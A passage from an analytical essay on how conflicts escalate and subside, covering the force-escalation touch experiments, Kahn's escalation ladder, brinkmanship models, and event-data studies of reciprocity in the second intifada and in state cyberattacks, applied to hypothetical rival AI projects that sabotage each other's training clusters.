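The force rose significantly in every pair, by an average of 38 percent per turn and by 3.2 newtons over eight turns. This is a reaction coefficient of 1.38, although people were aiming for exactly 1.

Shergill and colleagues traced this to the brain discounting sensations that it has caused. They asked 12 more people to reproduce a push on their left finger. These people pushed too hard when they pressed with their right finger, but were much more accurate when they set the force with a joystick that controlled a motor. Later work supports this part of the result. *Motor imagery involves predicting the sensory consequences of the imagined movement* (2018) reports the same excess across several studies, and *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (2025) models how errors of memory and prediction also affect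 the force people choose.

The evidence for runaway growth between two people is weaker. *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* (Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet, 2016) started its exchanges at 2 to 10 newtons, well above the original 0.25. In 16 pairs sitting on either side of a curtain, the force converged to about 2 or 3 newtons whatever the starting level. People tested alone with a robot returned too much force when the push was below 2 newtons and too little when it was above 2. Their reaction coefficient fell as the force rose, which would stop the growth at about the level where the 2003 exchanges ended.

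Takagi and colleagues also tested 15 pairs who faced each other. In 11 pairs, both partners returned much less force than they received, so the force decayed. In the other four, neither partner did. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was eye contact, physical closeness or watching the partner react.

A second distortion concerns what an act means. In *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*, Keysar and colleagues (2008) ran five experiments with the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. Some players gave away part of their own money and others took part of their partner's. People repaid giving in like measure but responded to taking more selfishly, even when both acts had left them with the same amount, and taking tended to escalate. Keysar told Scientific American that people thought a player who gave them $50 was more generous than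 one who took $30 of their $100, although the second left them with $70. He told Medical Xpress (2008) that the person who commits a slight doesn't realise how strongly the other feels it, and the other can't imagine that they don't realise.

People don't always escalate when they retaliate. *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict* (2024) describes a game in which partners chose how loud a blast of noise to give each other. A loud blast tended to draw a loud reply (a correlation of 0.44), but the blasts didn't get louder over the rounds.

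Little of the finding about touch applies to states. The bias comes from a mechanism of the nervous system, and it largely disappeared when people used a joystick. A government is closer to the joystick case, because it always acts through instruments and learns of the effects from reports. The arithmetic of escalation still applies, though, because any steady bias in measuring attacks compounds with every reply.

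States could easily have such a bias for different reasons. A knows every hour of training it lost to B's sabotage, but it sees only part of the damage its reply did to B. If A tries to match the damage it can see to its own losses, it will do more damage than it suffered. Estimating the size of this effect between governments would require data on their behaviour.

### What stops the growth

Growth at a constant rate can't continue forever. Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and Smith notes that economists usually add a budget limit. A rival may also run out of targets, since it can destroy a given cluster only once, and a software flaw may be useless after it has been exploited. Growth can also end because the conflict turns into something worse. Beckmann and colleagues suggest reading endless escalation as a sign that the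 conflict will at some point change its nature, for example from an arms race to open war.

A ceiling on each reply also doesn't end the fighting. If A and B each reply with 1.1 times the damage they received, up to a limit of 5 units, an incident of size 1 escalates to the ceiling in 17 moves. They then exchange blows of size 5 until something else intervenes. Faria and Martynyuk put their ceiling on the grievance terms, hoping that the human supply of hatred is finite. That alone wouldn't stop a race in which k₁k₂ exceeds a₁a₂, since the reaction terms would still drive it.

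Deliberate under-matching, which means aiming to return less than one has received, can end the exchange, but the reply must still be large enough to make attacks unprofitable. Suppose B gains 0.8 from each unit of sabotage and loses 1 from each unit of A's reply, and ignore all later rounds. To deter B, A must return more than 0.8 units for each unit it actually receives. If B replies at the same rate, A must also return less than 1 for errors to fade. If A knows that it overestimates attacks by 20 percent, it can aim for anything between 0.67 and 0.83 units per unit it perceives. But if it might be overestimating or underestimating them by 20 percent, no target guarantees both results, because A would have to aim above 1 to be sure of deterring B and below 0.83 to be sure of avoiding a spiral.

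The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed going further, with unprompted friendly acts. He called his plan, published in 1962, Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction (GRIT). One side announces a series of conciliatory steps, each small and reversible enough not to endanger its security, and takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates. The Belfer Center reports that President Kennedy knew Osgood's book when he approached the Soviet Union in 1963. Kennedy announced that the United States would not be the first to resume nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the two countries signed a partial test ban that summer.

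In Richardson's equations, a modest step could have a large effect. The two content but nervous sides have a tipping point at 10 each. If both have reached 10.5 and A cuts its level to 9, the total falls from 21 to 19.5, below the combined tipping point of 20, and the race begins to reverse. If both started at 15, the same cut would only slow the growth. With separate acts and ρ = 0.9, a friendly act of size 1 leads to ten units of goodwill in total, just as a hostile one leads to ten of hostility.

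Both calculations assume that B notices the step and answers friendly acts as strongly as hostile ones. Keysar's results cast doubt on the second assumption, and a state that stands down a secret sabotage unit can show its rival little evidence that it has done so. An aggressor could also take a few steps as small as Osgood's without losing much, though a long series would seriously weaken a side that means to attack.

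## Kahn's escalation ladder

The equations for reply size measure hostility on a smooth scale, but governments also care what kind of act they face. For example, most would treat a small air strike on a data centre as more serious than a costly computer intrusion. In *On Escalation* (1965), the American nuclear strategist Herman Kahn ranked such acts by seriousness on a ladder of 44 rungs. The ladder starts with a crisis that neither side takes quite seriously and ends with "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal.

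Kahn sorted the rungs into seven groups separated by six thresholds, which Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Managing Crises in the Information Age* lists in full.

| Group | Rungs | Examples | Threshold above the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Diplomatic gestures (2), solemn declarations (3) | Don't rock the boat |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Show of force (5), harassing acts of violence (8) | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
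| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war (12), nuclear ultimatums (16) | No nuclear use |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war (21 and 23) | Central sanctuary (the rivals' homelands) |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | Demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland (26), reciprocal reprisals (31) | Central war |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Formal declaration of general war (32) | City targeting |
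| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Trading cities one at a time (39), spasm war (44) | None |

If B sabotages A's cluster, the act probably belongs on rung 8, which includes violence through "clandestine or unattributed channels" in Kahn's text, as reproduced in Baloogan Campaign Wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*. A nuclear weapon first goes off on rung 15, "barely nuclear war", either by accident, without authority, or because a government uses it on purpose and pretends that it was an accident. Kahn placed this rung below the threshold of nuclear use because he expected the other side to accept the event as an accident or a limited episode.

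### What Kahn used the ladder for

According to Prospect's *Imagining Armageddon*, Kahn wanted to counter the idea that escalation would be an unstoppable rush to disaster. He used to ask audiences what the president would do if a Soviet strike destroyed New York. In a passage reprinted in Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), Kahn says that most people in 1965 wanted the president to call Moscow on the hot line. He thought that five years earlier, most would have chosen a massive response without trying to talk.

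The ladder gave planners a list of intermediate options. Kahn called it "a methodological device" and wrote that states need not follow any of the paths it shows. They can skip rungs or climb back down. He also compared it to a seven-floor department store where a government can choose among several options on each floor.

Kahn thought de-escalating was harder than escalating, because one aggressive side can start a quarrel but both sides usually have to agree to settle it. De-escalation can also have a hostile purpose. After the Battle of France, Hitler avoided provoking the British in the hope of making them less willing to go on fighting.

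Kahn also explained that a state might climb the ladder because, in many disputes, either side could win by making a greater effort if the other didn't match it. Kahn (1970) argues in *The Concept of Escalation* that the main deterrent is therefore the fear that the other side will react or even overreact, rather than the burden of the extra effort. In the equations for reply size, a rival's overreaction only made matters worse. By Kahn's argument, a rival's tendency to overreact also has some deterrent value, though an accidental step would still set off the overreaction.

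A side has escalation dominance if it has the advantage at every level of a conflict, so its rival can't gain by escalating. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits Kahn with the term. In a book published after his death in 1983, he set the demanding standard that Soviet leaders should always prefer conciliation to further conflict and escalation. An advantage on one part of the ladder isn't enough. If A is better at covert sabotage but B can answer with missile strikes that A can neither match nor absorb, B has a reason to escalate.

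### A crisis as a random walk

Kahn's ladder doesn't include a probability that a crisis will reach the top. To illustrate with a model that isn't Kahn's, suppose a ladder has N rungs, with peace at 0. Each exchange between the two sides moves the crisis up one rung with probability u and down one rung with probability 1 − u. The crisis ends when it returns to peace or reaches the top.

Let hᵢ be the chance of reaching the top from rung i. The next exchange leads to rung i + 1 or rung i − 1, so

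hᵢ = u·hᵢ₊₁ + (1 − u)·hᵢ₋₁,

which rearranges to

hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ = f·(hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁), where f = (1 − u)/u.

Each rung therefore adds f times as much to the chance as the rung below it did. Since the chance is 0 at peace and 1 at the top, adding up these steps gives

hᵢ = (1 − fⁱ)/(1 − fᴺ),

or i/N when u is exactly 1/2. The second column of the table applies this to a ladder of 20 rungs and a crisis that starts on rung 5.

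| Chance that an exchange moves up (u) | No threshold | Threshold above rung 10 | Threshold, with some misread acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 3.2% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 13.8% |
| 55% | 64.5% | 43.8% | 53.3% |

A small change in how the sides respond to each other makes a large difference, as it did when the reaction coefficient was close to 1. Adding rungs helps much only if the crisis isn't drifting upward. With 44 rungs instead of 20, the chance of reaching the top falls from 25 to 11 percent at u = 50 percent, but only from 64.5 to 63.3 percent at u = 55 percent.

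The third column adds a threshold between rungs 10 and 11. When the crisis is about to cross it, the side whose turn it is holds back four times in five, and the crisis stays on rung 10 until the next exchange. This reduces the danger by two thirds in the middle row but by only about a third in the bottom row, because a crisis that tends to escalate keeps returning to the threshold.

In the last column, one in ten upward moves from rung 10 is a mistake, in which a side overestimates the seriousness of the act it is answering and replies on rung 12. Nobody notices the threshold until the crisis has passed it, so nobody stops there. These mistakes undo about a third of the threshold's benefit in the middle row and almost half in the bottom row.

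The model's main weakness is that it keeps u the same on every rung, although governments might become more cautious or more committed to winning near the top. A better model would have each side decide whether to climb. Davis and Stan (1984) described such a model in *Concepts and Models of Escalation*, for automated war games at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US military. More recent experiments have had people and language models choose the rungs.

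### How strong the thresholds are

Kahn considered the line between using and not using nuclear weapons the clearest limit left once a war has begun, because it is easy to define and is backed by custom and emotion. But he thought two or three uses would weaken it, so that uncontrolled escalation was more likely after the second or third use than after the first. In the model's terms, each use would lower the four-in-five chance that a side holds back next time. An accidental use could have the same effect if the other side thought it was deliberate.

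Kahn expected governments with reliable command and control to be extremely careful after a first nuclear exchange, and not to respond blindly even to a deliberate attack. Arms Control Wonk (2009) objects that this whole literature relied on rational choice, which might be scarce by then. Nuclear-armed states have never exchanged nuclear strikes, so there is no direct evidence to settle the matter.

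Nuclear weapons get used in planners' scenarios, but nobody has used them in war since 1945. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, suggests that this is because the scenarios leave out the political difficulty of crossing the nuclear threshold. If so, planners may underestimate how often a threshold stops escalation.

Both sides must also believe in a threshold for it to hold. Brodie argued in *Escalation and Nuclear Option* (1965) that proposals to fight even a large war in Europe with conventional weapons alone could work only if the Soviets believed in the limit too.

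### Risk as an instrument

In the random walk, loss of control is an unwanted by-product of a crisis. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that states use it on purpose. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he considered how a state can threaten a war that would also destroy it. Nobody would believe that a state would start such a war deliberately, but it can take a step that creates some risk of accidental war and let the rival end the risk by giving way. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and the tactic is known as brinkmanship.

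Like Schelling, Kahn described escalation as a "competition in risk-taking", but their emphasis differed. Kahn thought nuclear annihilation was unlikely to happen by accident and worried more that nations would choose to escalate, whereas Schelling's threat works only if an accident is possible. Vick (1983), in *Some Thoughts on Deterrence*, combines these views by turning the ladder upside down, so that states climb down towards total war and can reach the bottom either one step at a time or by falling off.

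The political scientist Robert Powell turned brinkmanship into a formal game in the late 1980s. Two states take turns, and each can give way or raise the risk of disaster and leave the next decision to its rival. If a state expects the rival to give way after its next step, it does best to take that step as long as the risk is no higher than

(value of winning − value of giving way) / (value of winning − value of disaster).

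Powell calls this limit the state's resolve. If winning is worth 1, giving way 0 and disaster −9, resolve is 10 percent. The state would never choose disaster outright, but it would accept up to a one-in-ten chance of disaster in order to win.

Officials sometimes reason in similar terms. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that concern about Russian nuclear use helped make the United States reluctant to supply Ukraine with long-range weapons. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said that even a rise in the possibility "from 5 to 15 per cent" would be extremely serious. A government with a resolve of 10 percent would accept a 5 percent risk but refuse a 15 percent risk.

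Several acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable risk. Suppose two states with a resolve of 10 percent take turns raising the risk, and the steps carry a 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percent chance of disaster. Each step is worth taking if a state expects its rival to give way next. But if neither gives way before the fifth step is taken, the combined chance of disaster is 27 percent. This can happen because neither state knows the other's resolve. For the same reason, the more resolute state can lose if it overestimates its rival's resolve and gives way first.

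Brinkmanship needs some chance of an error of control, but an error of perception, such as misattribution, can leave the threatened side with no way to comply. If A wrongly blames B for the failure of A's cluster and raises the risk of war until the sabotage stops, B has nothing to stop. B could offer some other concession, but A might take that as an admission of guilt.

### Disputed and missing rungs

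Two sides may also put the same act on different rungs. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb Army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles to hit an air-defence target for purely practical reasons. Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw this first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation. Italy, itself a NATO member, refused to host American F-117 stealth fighters because it thought using them would be highly escalatory, while American commanders saw little political difference between an F-117 and an F-16 dropping the same bombs. If B thinks its reply is on A's rung but A thinks it is two rungs higher, both can escalate while each believes it is only matching the other.

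Cyber operations are especially hard to place on the ladder. Rung 8 fits sabotage that sets A's training back a week, but if the same intrusion decided the AI race, A might consider it as serious as an open attack. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) say in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and that the seriousness of an attack on AI infrastructure will probably depend on how much a state's military relies on it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction has its own proposed ladder, but it would work only if a rival accepted the order of its rungs.

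A crisis may also bypass the middle of the ladder. In *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020), Rebecca Hersman argues that states could move suddenly and unintentionally from conflict below the level of conventional war to strategic conflict. Generous and colleagues apply this argument to AI, which they think could help covert activity turn a minor crisis into a major war. In the random walk, this would be a much longer jump than the one from rung 10 to rung 12. With u at 50 percent and no threshold, a jump from rung 5 to rung 15 would raise the chance of reaching the top from 25 to 75 percent.

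Conflicts can also spread sideways, to other issues or theatres. The Strategy Bridge's *Reconstructing the Ladder* gives the example of China's refusal in 2021 to separate climate cooperation from its wider relations with the United States. Kahn allowed for some of this on rung 13, where a state retaliates outside the main theatre of conflict.

Kahn's defenders can fairly reply that he never claimed every crisis would follow his list. According to the Georgetown article, written eight months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the ladder held up well once adapted to that war, although some steps came late or not at all. For instance, Ukraine did not break off diplomatic relations (rung 10) until the day Russia invaded (rung 12). But an analyst who can skip and reorder rungs can fit the ladder to almost any war, so a good fit afterwards is weak evidence that the ladder could have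 predicted the next step.

A more useful response is to build a ladder for each dispute. Jones (1980), in *Escalation Space and Assumptions about Enemy Motivations*, uses separate ladders for each side's declared policy, the weapons in use and the targets. An analyst marks where a confrontation stands on each and lists the steps open to the enemy. Choosing which steps to watch requires assumptions about how the enemy makes decisions, and Jones asks analysts to state them explicitly. For A and B, an analyst could then judge whether an intrusion is a mild weapon separately from whether a training cluster is a vital target.

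Generous and colleagues recommend that states agree on clear norms about attacks on AI infrastructure. This could create a threshold that both sides recognise, but it would also make false alarms more dangerous. If A has publicly declared its clusters off limits, it will find it harder to hold back after an apparent attack while its engineers check the cooling pumps.

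## What event data show about reciprocity between states

The formal models take the size of a reply as given. To estimate it for real governments, researchers need a record of what each side did to the other and when, and for most rivalries the best available record is news reports.

### From news reports to numbers

Event data are lists of acts taken from news reports. For each report, a human coder or a computer program records who acted, toward whom, and what kind of act it was. The political scientist Charles McClelland devised one of the standard sets of categories for the World Event/Interaction Survey (WEIS), which covered 1966 to 1978.

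A protest and an air raid each count as one event, so a list of acts doesn't show whether relations got better or worse. For *A Conflict-Cooperation Scale for WEIS Events Data*, Goldstein (1992) had a small panel of international relations faculty rate how hostile or friendly each type of act was. On the resulting scale, set out in *Goldstein Scale for WEIS Data*, a military attack counts −10, a formal complaint −2.4, a meeting 1 and a substantive agreement 6.5. When Goldstein used the scale to repeat several earlier studies of reciprocity between great powers, the results became slightly more significant.

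Researchers then add up the scores for each day, week or month. Schrodt's *Event Data* gives the example of the Palestinian uprising that began in December 1987. A program coded Reuters stories about Israelis and Palestinians, and the scores became a monthly series in which negative numbers mean conflict.

Adding up the scores loses information. A month with one military attack and two substantive agreements scores +3, the same as a month with three meetings. Some researchers avoid the problem by keeping conflict and cooperation in separate series, or by counting something simpler, such as deaths.

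### How a regression finds a reply

If A and B are hostile in the same months, they may be answering each other, or each may simply be continuing its own policy. Vector autoregression (VAR) tries to separate these explanations. It uses one forecasting equation for each side, based on what both sides did in the recent past. With a memory of one day, the equation for A is

A's hostility today = c + m·(A's hostility yesterday) + b·(B's hostility yesterday) + surprise.

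The constant c is the hostility that A shows regardless of what happened yesterday. The coefficient m measures A's momentum, and b measures its reply to B. The surprise is whatever the equation does not predict. Most studies include more than one past day, each with its own coefficients.

Suppose m is 0.4 and b is 0.2. If B commits one extra act of size 1, A's hostility rises by 0.2 the next day, by 0.08 the day after through A's own momentum, then by 0.032, and so on. The total is

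b/(1 − m),

or 0.33. This is an estimate of A's reaction coefficient, provided that B doesn't act again in the meantime.

A Granger test, named after the economist Clive Granger, checks whether B's past acts improve a forecast of A's behaviour that already uses A's own past behaviour. If they do, B's acts "Granger-cause" A's. The term overstates what the test shows, because a useful predictor need not be a cause; a falling barometer, for example, predicts a storm but doesn't cause it.

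### Great powers and regional wars

Goldstein and Freeman applied this method to the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Their book *Three-Way Street* (1990) covers 1948 to 1987 and compares three sets of event data, which guards against the quirks of any one. Some scholars argued that great powers mostly follow bureaucratic routine, doing this month what they did last month. Others thought they reciprocate, or that they act on what they expect a rival to do. In *U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), Goldstein and Freeman found a stable mixture of routine and reciprocity, with both m and b positive in the equation above.

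States can also do the opposite of reciprocating, by giving way under pressure and taking advantage of kindness. Goldstein and Pevehouse (1997), in *Reciprocity, Bullying, and International Cooperation*, call this inverse response, or bullying. They built weekly series of conflict and cooperation in the Bosnian war of 1992 to 1995 from machine-coded news and found both reciprocity and inverse response. The Bosnian Serb forces became more cooperative toward the Bosnian government after NATO punished them, as Jervis's deterrence model predicts. Serbia, their patron, became more cooperative toward that government after NATO cooperated with Serbia.

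Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues (2001) studied a broader sample in *Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97*, covering 12 pairs of states or peoples in two periods, 1979–90 and 1991–95. Nearly all the pairs in sustained conflict reciprocated, and so did most of the others. Only a few states or peoples, including Iraq, the Israelis and the Palestinians, responded significantly to American actions.

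Yet reciprocity alone didn't predict whether a pair's relations would improve. Goldstein and colleagues found that long-term cooperation grew only where the parties responded to each other, to the United States or to both, but many parties that responded saw no such growth. This is to be expected if reciprocity means repaying both friendly and hostile acts, because two sides that do so can stay hostile for decades if neither makes a friendly move.

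In *Influence Strategies, Success, and War*, Leng and Wheeler (1979) studied bargaining in 20 serious disputes between states in the twentieth century. They classified each side's main strategy as bullying, reciprocating, appeasing or trial and error. Reciprocating was the most effective way to avoid a diplomatic defeat without going to war, and it worked particularly well against a bully. The result favours something like tit-for-tat, but 20 disputes is a small sample for comparing pairs of four strategies. Governments also choose their strategies, so a state may reciprocate because it faces a rival it can match, and it might have avoided defeat anyway.

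Retaliation can take a different form from the act that provoked it. *Verbal attacks on terrorist groups increase violence against civilians* (2024) used a form of VAR to study the Islamic State (ISIS) and the governments opposing it. ISIS responded to hostile statements mainly by attacking civilians. These attacks peaked two days after a statement and continued for another two weeks, and ISIS responded more strongly to statements than to physical attacks. On a single scale of conflict, this would count as escalation by ISIS, although ISIS may have timed its attacks for reasons that had little to do with the size of the provocation.

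### The second intifada

The most closely debated case is the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in September 2000. By January 2005, more than 3,200 Palestinians and about 1,000 Israelis had died. Deaths are easier to count than diplomatic gestures, but several teams that analysed much the same daily figures disagree about whether both sides retaliated.

In *The Cycle of Violence?*, Jaeger and Paserman (2008) estimated how killings by each side in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict depended on deaths on both sides over the previous 14 days. They found that Israel responded predictably to Israeli deaths, but they found no significant Palestinian response to Palestinian deaths. In a 2005 working version, they concluded that no evidence supports the popular view of the conflict as tit-for-tat.

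But a Palestinian group may retaliate without killing anyone. In *Both sides retaliate in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*, Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2010) added the Qassam rockets fired from Gaza, most of which caused no deaths, and found that Palestinians retaliated too. In a VoxEU column, Jaeger and Paserman had already listed non-lethal violence as a subject for later research.

Golan and Rosenblatt (2011) challenged the statistics in *Revisiting the statistical analysis of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict*. They suggested that the pattern of violence might have changed over the period, which could make the usual tests misleading. They also pointed out that the forecasting errors didn't follow the bell curve those tests assume. Haushofer, Biletzki and Kanwisher (2011) answered in *Reply to Golan et al* that changes over time did not affect their conclusions and that the reanalysis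 confirmed retaliation by both sides.

Asali, Abu-Qarn and Beenstock, in *The Cycle of Violence in the Second Intifada*, reanalysed Jaeger and Paserman's deaths-only data and also found retaliation by both sides. They distinguish the "kill-ratio" from the "cumulative response". The kill-ratio, which is b/(1 − m) in the earlier example, is the number of people one side eventually kills for each death it suffers if the other side then holds back. The cumulative response also includes the further killings that follow when both sides keep responding.

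| Estimate, using 14 days of the past | Palestinian deaths per Israeli death | Israeli deaths per Palestinian death |
|---|---|---|
| Jaeger and Paserman, cumulative response | 2.19 | 0.25 |
| Asali and colleagues, cumulative response | 1.62 | 0.18 |
| Asali and colleagues, kill-ratio | 1.32 | 0.09 |

Jaeger and Paserman estimated the Palestinian response at 0.25, with a standard error of 0.15. This estimate is positive but too imprecise to establish a Palestinian reaction or rule one out.

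Much of the dispute concerns how many days to include. Israel could strike back quickly under a single command. Palestinian groups were decentralised, faced roadblocks and often failed, so their replies came late and irregularly. A test that estimates a separate effect for each of 14 days can miss a weak response spread across them. The probability of seeing an apparent Palestinian reaction at least as strong by chance was 23 percent with 14 days and 7 percent with eight, the number favoured by standard criteria. Both are above the conventional 5 percent limit.

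Asali and colleagues got clearer results by dropping the days that seemed to have no effect and testing the rest, but this selection makes a significant result more likely even in random data. They also argue from their own simulations, in which Jaeger and Paserman's test found a Palestinian reaction about 11 percent of the time when none existed, instead of the intended 5 percent. That error seems to be in the wrong direction for their argument, because a test that finds reactions too often can't explain why Jaeger and Paserman failed to find one.

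Their better evidence is that the Palestinian kill-ratio, which adds up the effects of all the days, is significant even with the original 14 days. They also tried two models suited to data with many zeros, since no Israelis died on 81 percent of days and no Palestinians on 39 percent. With 14 days, the probability of a chance result fell to 1 percent in one model and was 8 percent in the other. Together with the rocket evidence, these results make it more likely than not that Palestinians retaliated to some extent, but more slowly than Israel and much less lethally.

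The kill-ratios also allow a rough test of whether the violence kept itself going. An exchange dies out only if their product is below 1, and here it is 1.32 × 0.094, or about 0.12. Reprisals for reprisals therefore added only about 14 percent to the deaths that followed directly from an attack.

Asali and colleagues conclude that Israeli self-restraint would have reduced the number of Israeli victims by 43 percent. This estimate assumes that Israel would have stopped its follow-up attacks as well as its retaliation. Israeli attacks tended to be followed by more Israeli attacks even without a new Palestinian one, and the Palestinians responded to those too. Most of the estimated reduction comes from stopping these follow-up attacks.

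An average of 0.63 Israelis and 2.05 Palestinians died each day. Multiplying each side's average deaths by its kill-ratio gives a rough estimate of how many people it killed per day in reply to recent killings. By this estimate, such replies account for about 40 percent of Palestinian deaths and 30 percent of Israeli deaths. The remaining deaths had other causes, or were replies to events that were more than two weeks old or killed nobody. A conflict can therefore last for years even if its reaction coefficient is far too low to sustain it by itself, because new attacks keep starting new exchanges.

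The form of the attack mattered too. Jaeger and Paserman (2009), in *Shape of Things to Come*, studied suicide bombings and Israel's targeted killings of Palestinian leaders. Bombings that killed at least one Israeli led to more Palestinian deaths. Targeted killings reduced the violence that Palestinian groups carried out. The violence they intended, including failed attempts, rose with targeted killings when there were few of them and fell when there were many. A little punishment may therefore provoke while a lot deters or disables, and a constant reaction coefficient cannot represent that change.

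### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks between states are the closest precedents for A and B sabotaging each other's clusters. Valeriano and Maness (2014) listed such attacks in *The dynamics of cyber conflict between rival antagonists*, and the list grew into the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Dispute data. For 2001 to 2011, they found incidents between only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals, and most of the incidents were mild. None started a war, though some, such as the attacks on Georgian websites during Russia's 2008 invasion, accompanied one.

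In *The Impact of Cyber Conflict on International Relations*, Maness and Valeriano (2016) then compared cyber incidents with weekly scores of conflict and cooperation. Denial of service, which overloads a website with traffic, was the only method of attack that had a significant effect on relations between the states. It is a fairly crude method, but the public notices it at once. A government can more easily keep quiet about stolen files or a damaged machine.

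Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019) tested for replies more directly in *Invisible Digital Front*. They collected data on 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 acts of physical violence from the war in eastern Ukraine between 2014 and 2016, and used vector autoregression (VAR) to test which attacks predicted later ones. The two sides' ground forces responded strongly to each other. The hackers hardly responded to the fighting or to the other side's hackers, and their attacks had no discernible effect on the battlefield. Data from Syria gave similar results.

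Many of the Ukrainian attacks were disruptions by loosely organised groups that announced their own successes, so Kostyuk and Zhukov's results may not apply to an intelligence agency that spends a year preparing to disable one cluster. Cyber replies are seldom prompt, partly because they need preparation. An army can return fire within minutes, but a hacker needs access to a suitable target, and being attacked doesn't provide it.

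Iran's apparent response to Stuxnet illustrates the delay. The worm became public in 2010. The largest wave of denial-of-service attacks on American banks began in September 2012, and American officials attributed it to Iran and thought it was partly retaliation for Stuxnet. If they were right, Iran answered one cyberattack with another, but about two years later and with a different sort of damage. A VAR with 14 days of lags would count the attacks on the banks as unprovoked.

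States have occasionally answered hackers with physical force. In May 2019, the Israeli military bombed a building in Gaza that it said Hamas hackers were using. The two sides were already exchanging heavy fire, so the bombing is weak evidence of what a cyberattack would lead to in peacetime.

Known cyberattacks rarely draw a prompt reply in kind and very rarely lead to open violence. Victims may choose restraint because most attacks are mild, may be unsure whom to blame, or may reply in secret. Only the first explanation would reassure A and B, but sabotage that could decide an AI race would be far more serious than almost anything in the data.

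### How missing and misordered acts distort the estimates

Secret replies reduce the number of cases and also make reciprocity look weaker than it is. Suppose A answers 80 percent of B's attacks the next day, B does the same to A, and the press reports a random half of all attacks. A researcher would find replies to only about 40 percent of the reported attacks. Half of the reported replies would also appear unprovoked, because the attacks they answered were never reported. The product of the two coefficients would appear to be 0.16 instead of 0.64.

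Uneven press coverage also biases the estimates. During a crisis, editors send more reporters and print smaller incidents, so the recorded hostility of both sides can rise together even if neither side's behaviour has changed. This makes reciprocity look stronger. Secrecy biases the estimates in the opposite direction, and nobody can be sure which effect is larger for a given pair of states.

Anticipation can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. If A learns that B plans to sabotage A's cluster next week, A may strike first. If B then goes ahead, the data show an unprovoked attack by A followed by retaliation from B. Asali and colleagues argue that their estimates are causal because the forecasting errors on different days are uncorrelated, so no omitted influence carries over from one day to the next. But a warning received on one day could prompt A's early strike without making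 the errors correlated across days.

The results also depend on whether the data are grouped by day, week or month. If an attack and its reply fall in the same week, weekly data can't show which came first. Jaeger and Paserman reported that their finding held at different levels of aggregation, but Asali and colleagues note that it held only partly. In weekly data, Israel appeared to react when the equation included the previous four weeks, but not when it included only the previous two. Israel also appeared to react in monthly data when the equation included the previous month, but not in any version that grouped the data into two-week periods. The estimated Palestinian response was statistically insignificant in all of these versions.

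Event data also leave out what each side believed, because they record only what a reporter said happened. If A mistakes a hardware fault for sabotage and retaliates, the press may report A's attack, but it can't report the false alarm that led to it. Event data can therefore help estimate how strongly a state replies, but they can't show how many exchanges began with a mistake.

### Which models the estimates favour

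States reciprocate, but they also follow their own routines, and in the one case with comparable estimates for both sides, the exchange faded quickly. This pattern is closer to generous tit-for-tat or to a stable version of Richardson's equations. Plain tit-for-tat fits poorly, because in that model a single error sets off full-strength retaliation that never ends. The first two models are hard to tell apart in the data, because a state that answers half of all attacks at full strength has the same average coefficient as one that answers every attack at half strength.

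The intifada figures fit a Richardson model with strong grievances better than one with strong reactions. Richardson's grievance terms, like the constant c in the regression, produce hostility regardless of what the rival has just done. If this is right, persuading two such enemies to retaliate less would reduce the violence, but most of it would continue.

A weak measured reaction is also compatible with Acemoglu and Wolitzky's conflict trap. Both sides in the trap attack in every round, so a Granger test would find no reciprocity between them, even though a single misread act started the conflict. To detect the trap, a researcher would have to compare relations before and after the first incident and know that the incident was a mistake.

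The estimates also don't settle the argument between the spiral and deterrence models. In Bosnia, one party yielded to punishment and another responded to cooperation. The targeted killings seemed to provoke violence at a low level and suppress it at a high one. A government that wants to predict its rival's response would learn more from that rival's past behaviour than from an average over many pairs of states, but for secret sabotage between AI projects there is hardly any past behaviour to study.

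## Experiments and war games with people and language models

In an experiment, unlike in event data, the researcher introduces the mistakes and knows exactly which attacks were accidents. But experiments are less realistic, because the players are mostly students, members of the public or language models, and their decisions don't put a real country at risk.

### People in games with accidents

For *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money in a Harvard laboratory. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the other player received 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so games lasted eight rounds on average. In the main version, the computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8, so at least one of the two moves was reversed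 in almost a quarter of rounds. Players saw both moves as carried out and were told when their own move had been reversed, but not when the other player's had.

Errors this common can destroy deterrence. When cooperation gives the other side 3 points, tit-for-tat would deter attacks in a game without errors, because δ is 7/8, above the threshold of 2/3. But when one move in eight misfires, constant attack is the only equilibrium at that benefit. Cooperative equilibria still exist when the benefit is 4 points or more. The table shows the moves players intended in the last four games of each session.

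| Benefit to the other player | Error rate | Cooperated in round 1 | Cooperated in all rounds | Excused a first attack | Returned to peace after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 54% | 32% | 17% or 29% | 15% |
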